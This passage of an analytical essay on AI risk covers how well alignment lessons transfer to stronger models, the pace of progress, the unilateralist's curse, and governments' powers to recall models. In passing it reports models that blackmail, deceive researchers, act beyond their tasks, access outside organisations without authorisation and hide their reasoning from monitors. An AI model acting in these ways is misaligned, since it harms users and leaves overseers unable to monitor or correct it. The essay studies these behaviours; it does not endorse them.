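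So alignment training can carry over to very different situations. But Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale to stronger models, and that today's models aren't capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic. All of this evidence comes from what Yudkowsky and Soares call "Before", the period when AI isn't yet powerful enough to kill everyone.

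Another experiment did test stronger models, though only slightly stronger ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But every fault already had a public benchmark, so this is good evidence about known faults and very little about new ones.

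Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many methods and found that the obvious ones had narrow effects. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a developer might not anticipate poor generalization. Two models can go through identical alignment training and adopt different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier.

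New faults can also appear without an obvious precursor. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a fault that was essentially absent from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so studying Sol more would probably not have revealed it.

Stronger models may also be harder to observe. Developers often monitor a model for trouble by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than Sol's. In Wiener's medical comparison, this is the beginning of ataxia, because developers can still switch a model off but have less information about when to do so.

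Christiano seems right that we can learn a good deal from weaker models, since Anthropic found the blackmail problem in a test and learned from it how to train later models. Yudkowsky also seems right that a lesson can fail when conditions change. We can't infer from either point how large a change the best current methods could withstand. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

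### How fast correction has to be

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the problem as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast people correct it. Nobody can measure the first directly, but the pace of AI progress gives some idea of how long developers have to respond.

METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's earlier estimate of seven months. If a fault first appears at one task length and becomes dangerous at a longer one, the time available to respond is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the two lengths.

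| Growth in task length before the fault becomes dangerous | Time if it doubles every 3.6 months | Time if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 47 months |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5, the first model with the broader remedies, that November. At the current pace, task length would grow about 3.2 times in those six months. A remedy that takes six months would arrive in time if task length had to grow tenfold between a fault appearing and becoming dangerous, but too late if it only had to double. A rollback is much faster, but it doesn't show developers how to build the next model safely.

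The pace itself is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%, while one kind of systematic error could change the task lengths by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size shifts the dates by only about four months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious doubt. At an 80% success rate, the tasks that AI completes are 33 times shorter inside OpenAI and 41 times shorter inside Google than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. If real work improved at the same pace as the benchmark, this gap would delay the dates by about a year and a half. Naam finds that real work is improving more slowly, which would make the delay longer. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year, but METR's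 November figure is still almost exactly tenfold a year.

Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. A model could get much better at programming without getting any better at deceiving people, or the reverse.

AI may also speed up correction, as Christiano argued in 2022. Chen and colleagues' agents found better methods than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents trained the target model for only about 30 minutes per attempt. But parts of correction depend on people using a system and noticing what goes wrong. Suppose a correction takes six months, with two months of collecting evidence from use and four months of research. If AI doubles the speed of the research and of progress in general, the correction takes four months, but task length doubles every 1.8 months. Task length then grows 4.7 times during each correction instead of 3.2 times, so developers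 fall further behind.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. For lessons to keep up, developers would have to notice faults sooner or slow down progress.

### Which predictions would settle it

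In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the case for doom is hard to test. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares don't present "a testable theory that can be falsified with data". The objection has some merit. If weak systems misbehave, that seems to support Yudkowsky, and if they behave well, he can say that they would do so whether or not their goals were good, until they could win a conflict with humans.

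Scoring events afterwards doesn't help much. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky counted one news item as slight evidence for Christiano's view that progress is gradual. About two weeks later he wrote that EfficientZero, a game-playing system, falsified that view as applied to modern AI, if the reports about it were true. Neither had said beforehand how much a result like EfficientZero should count.

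Dated forecasts are better, but most of them concern the pace of progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AI in 2027 that can beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. We will know by January 2028 whose forecast was closer. But they also disagreed about how much we can learn about future AIs from the good behaviour of current ones, and neither forecast tests that.

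It would be useful for developers to file predictions with an outside body before training each new model. They would predict how often the model will show each known fault and how many serious faults will appear that no earlier model had, then record how long each of these new faults took to find and fix. If Christiano is right, the predictions should be fairly accurate and most serious faults should appear first in a mild form. If Yudkowsky is right, the prediction errors should be largest where a model's circumstances change, such as when it first works for weeks without supervision or can first copy itself to other computers.

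Ordinary releases make this test too easy, because each model differs only a little from the last. Developers could make it harder by skipping generations. They could develop an alignment method using only models from two years ago, predict how well it will work on the newest model, and then try it on that model inside a secure laboratory. A method that fails this test may still be good enough for small changes between models, but nobody should rely on it for a large one.

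Even if lessons carried over in ten generations out of ten, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. After 50 successes, it could still be as high as 6%. Those figures also assume that the next step resembles the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky denies that this is true of the critical try. A record of failures would be much easier to interpret. If developers often mispredict harmless models, they have no good reason to trust their predictions about a dangerous one.

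## Whether one developer can hold back when others do not

Waiting keeps a developer's options open only if no rival permanently releases a similar system in the meantime. In the two-period example from the section on waiting, which had only one developer, deploying a system permanently was worth 4 on average, and waiting a period to learn whether it was safe was worth 8. If there is a 40% chance that a rival permanently releases a similar system at the start, waiting is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. If the rival is certain to release, waiting is worth 4, the same as deploying at once.

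A rival might release a system because it wrongly believes the system is safe. It might also know the danger and release the system anyway because it is afraid of falling behind.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that honest mistakes alone can make a group act too often. In their model, each of N agents can take a step that affects everyone, and takes it only if it seems to do more good than harm. Their estimates contain independent random errors. If the step is harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly judging it to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

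1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of developers | Each is wrong 1% of the time | Each is wrong 5% of the time | Each is wrong 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 58% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 82% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 97% |

The 16% column matches an example in the paper, where the step is moderately harmful and the typical error is as large as the harm. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%.

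The group in the model errs because its most optimistic member decides, and the highest of 20 estimates is usually too high. This happens even though no member is selfish or too optimistic on average. Overly cautious developers don't prevent a good release as long as one developer goes ahead. For ten developers to be as safe together as one developer with a 5% error rate, each would have to be wrong only about 0.5% of the time.

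Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits could do little harm. They note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the action, though they may still waste effort undoing it or fight over whether it should stand.

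The 40% figure depends on the errors being independent. If all ten developers relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all make the same errors, and the chance of a release would stay at 5%. AI developers share many methods and benchmarks, so the true figure is probably between the two. However, the model leaves out profit, which gives every developer a reason to find its own product safe.

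### Three remedies and the opposite error

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning agents should become less willing to act alone, and describe three ways to do this.

The first is to share evidence and reasoning. This may not produce agreement, and sometimes people want to keep the evidence itself secret, such as a method for attacking computers.

Agents can also discount their own judgment. A developer about to release something its rivals have held back should ask what it would mean if it were the most optimistic of them. In one of the paper's examples, the value of the step and agents' errors in estimating it both follow a standard normal distribution. An agent on its own should act if its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw that affects all agents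 as such. But an agent can make this correction only if it has some idea of how many others could act, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually do the calculation.

Finally, agents can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do, by obeying a law or holding a vote. If ten developers vote and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, a majority approves a harmful release only about three times in a million. Voting helps much less if their errors are correlated, and not at all if they all make the same mistakes.

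Who votes also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people never developed the ability to take a step because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies would leave out the public and everyone who decided not to start a company because they thought AI was too dangerous. National laws don't solve the problem between countries, since the country with the most favourable view of a step is the most likely to allow it.

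The opposite error occurs when everyone has to agree. If a good plan needs the consent of ten parties and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. The paper's examples include vetoes in the UN Security Council. An agreement to slow down AI that works only if every leading developer joins is vulnerable in the same way, as is a rule that lets any one company veto a rival's model.

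Conformity can also suppress actions that turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most officials who could have done the same presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures, and that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg. The objection seems weaker for AI releases, because a company that holds back a model can usually release it later but can't recall published weights.

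### What a developer loses by waiting

Better judgment doesn't help if developers already agree about the danger. Suppose two companies, A and B, each expect to earn 5 if both wait. If only one rushes, it takes 4 from the other. Each company that rushes also adds to the risk of a disaster, which lowers each company's expected earnings by 3.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
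| A rushes | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 1 if it rushes, and the same is true for B. So both rush and each gets −1, although each would have earned 5 if both had waited.

The result changes if rushing takes only 2 from the other company. Rushing then gains a company 2 in sales but adds 3 in risk, so both wait. How much a company can gain by rushing depends largely on how close its rivals are. If they are only weeks apart, a short delay can decide who reaches customers first. A company that is two years ahead can spend a few months on safety and still be first.

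The length of a developer's lead also limits how much good a delay does. Suppose a developer withholds a dangerous ability for 12 months, but its nearest rival releases the same ability after 5. The delay keeps the ability out of public use for only 5 months, and the careful developer then spends 7 months behind. If the developer had an 18-month lead, the delay would keep the ability out of public use for the full 12 months, and the developer would still be ahead. Holding back therefore does more good, and sets the developer back less, when its lead is longer.

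Current leads are short. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so an agreement among American companies wouldn't cover them. But if followers learn partly from the leader's public models, withholding a model also slows them down a little.

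### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

One company held back on its own in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, which would have made those faults more serious.

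The decision counts against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible, but OpenAI probably gave up fairly little by making it. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and could keep selling it. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, only about a month after the planned launch of the shelved model. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon in between. We can't infer from a delay of about a month that any developer would accept a delay of a year while its rivals carried on.

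### What the employees asked for

Many people inside AI companies say the companies can't slow down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It says "intense competitive pressure" makes companies and countries reluctant to slow down by themselves. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Summer Yue, whose agent had deleted her emails in February.

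In a joint statement, 1,134 AI staff asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to pause or slow down later and did not ask anyone to do so now. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

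Their request fits the argument about racing, since each company in the example would gladly wait if it were sure the other would too. But signing required little of them, and blaming rivals for its speed is convenient for a company. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would also like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The first of the three steps Amodei proposed in September is one a company can take alone.

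### The antitrust suit

But an agreement to slow down may be illegal. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported his proposals. They also cite *Pacing the Frontier* as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

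The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with a collective agreement, which they call a "shortcut." They don't object if a company slows down by itself, or if companies ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. But a company that slows down alone is at a competitive disadvantage, which the kind of agreement they oppose might prevent.

The plaintiffs may still be right about the law and the danger. Companies that agree to compete less usually harm their customers, and safety would make a good excuse. But the plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement, and several chief executives welcoming an essay on the same day is fairly weak evidence of one.

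Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws before starting work. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. Even if the suit fails, the threat of more lawsuits may make companies reluctant to discuss a joint delay.

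### The European power of recall

A government can solve the companies' problem by imposing the same delay on all of them. The most explicit law for this is Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and take no further action.

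These powers came into force on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's guidance to companies. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as the last of three stages. The Commission's AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and finally ask for changes or a withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

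So far the Commission seems to have used only the early stages. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). There is no sign that it had recalled any by early December.

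Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report, describes requests about two incidents that summer, the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. The power to take a model off the market seems poorly suited to one still in testing.

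The office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. A provider could also comply with a withdrawal order by leaving the European market and still selling the model elsewhere.

### The American position

The United States forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline in June, without a law designed for that purpose. The Commerce Department issued the order under its export-control powers, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented.

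Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The episode shows how easily a government can remove a hosted model for reasons outsiders can't check.

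The rules are looser for published weights. The United States doesn't appear to require a general licence to publish them, and according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, analysts have pointed out since January 2025 that export rules exempt them. A federal framework from August 2026 calls for developers to submit some models for testing before release, but the testing is voluntary. According to Ramkumar (2026) in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts open-weight models from American companies.

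The government therefore reviews some releases that a developer could later withdraw but exempts open-weight releases, which nobody can withdraw. If irreversibility were its main concern, it would do the reverse. The exemption makes some sense because the most capable American models are closed, and a review would burden American open-weight developers without affecting their Chinese competitors. But this argument weakens as open-weight models get closer to the best closed ones in capability.

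A licensing law might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

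### What would show that coordinated restraint works

Scientists have managed a joint pause before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. This is encouraging, but the pause lasted well under a year, and the scientists weren't competing for a market like the one for AI.

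A convincing test for AI would need several developers to name a condition in advance, such as a particular result on an alignment test, and promise that all of them would stop if any one met it. Outside inspectors with access to the companies' computers and staff would then check that all of them had stopped. The companies would also have to give something up by waiting. If they would have waited anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, the delay would be no evidence that the agreement worked.

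The length of the pause also determines what it can test. If the nearest outsider is five months behind, a two-month pause can show whether the members keep their promises, but it would take a longer one, say eight months, to test whether the agreement holds once outsiders catch up. The agreement would have failed if a member secretly continued, or if an outsider released the same dangerous ability before anyone had learned how to make it safe. An attempt to cheat that inspectors caught within days would be more reassuring than a pause without inspections.
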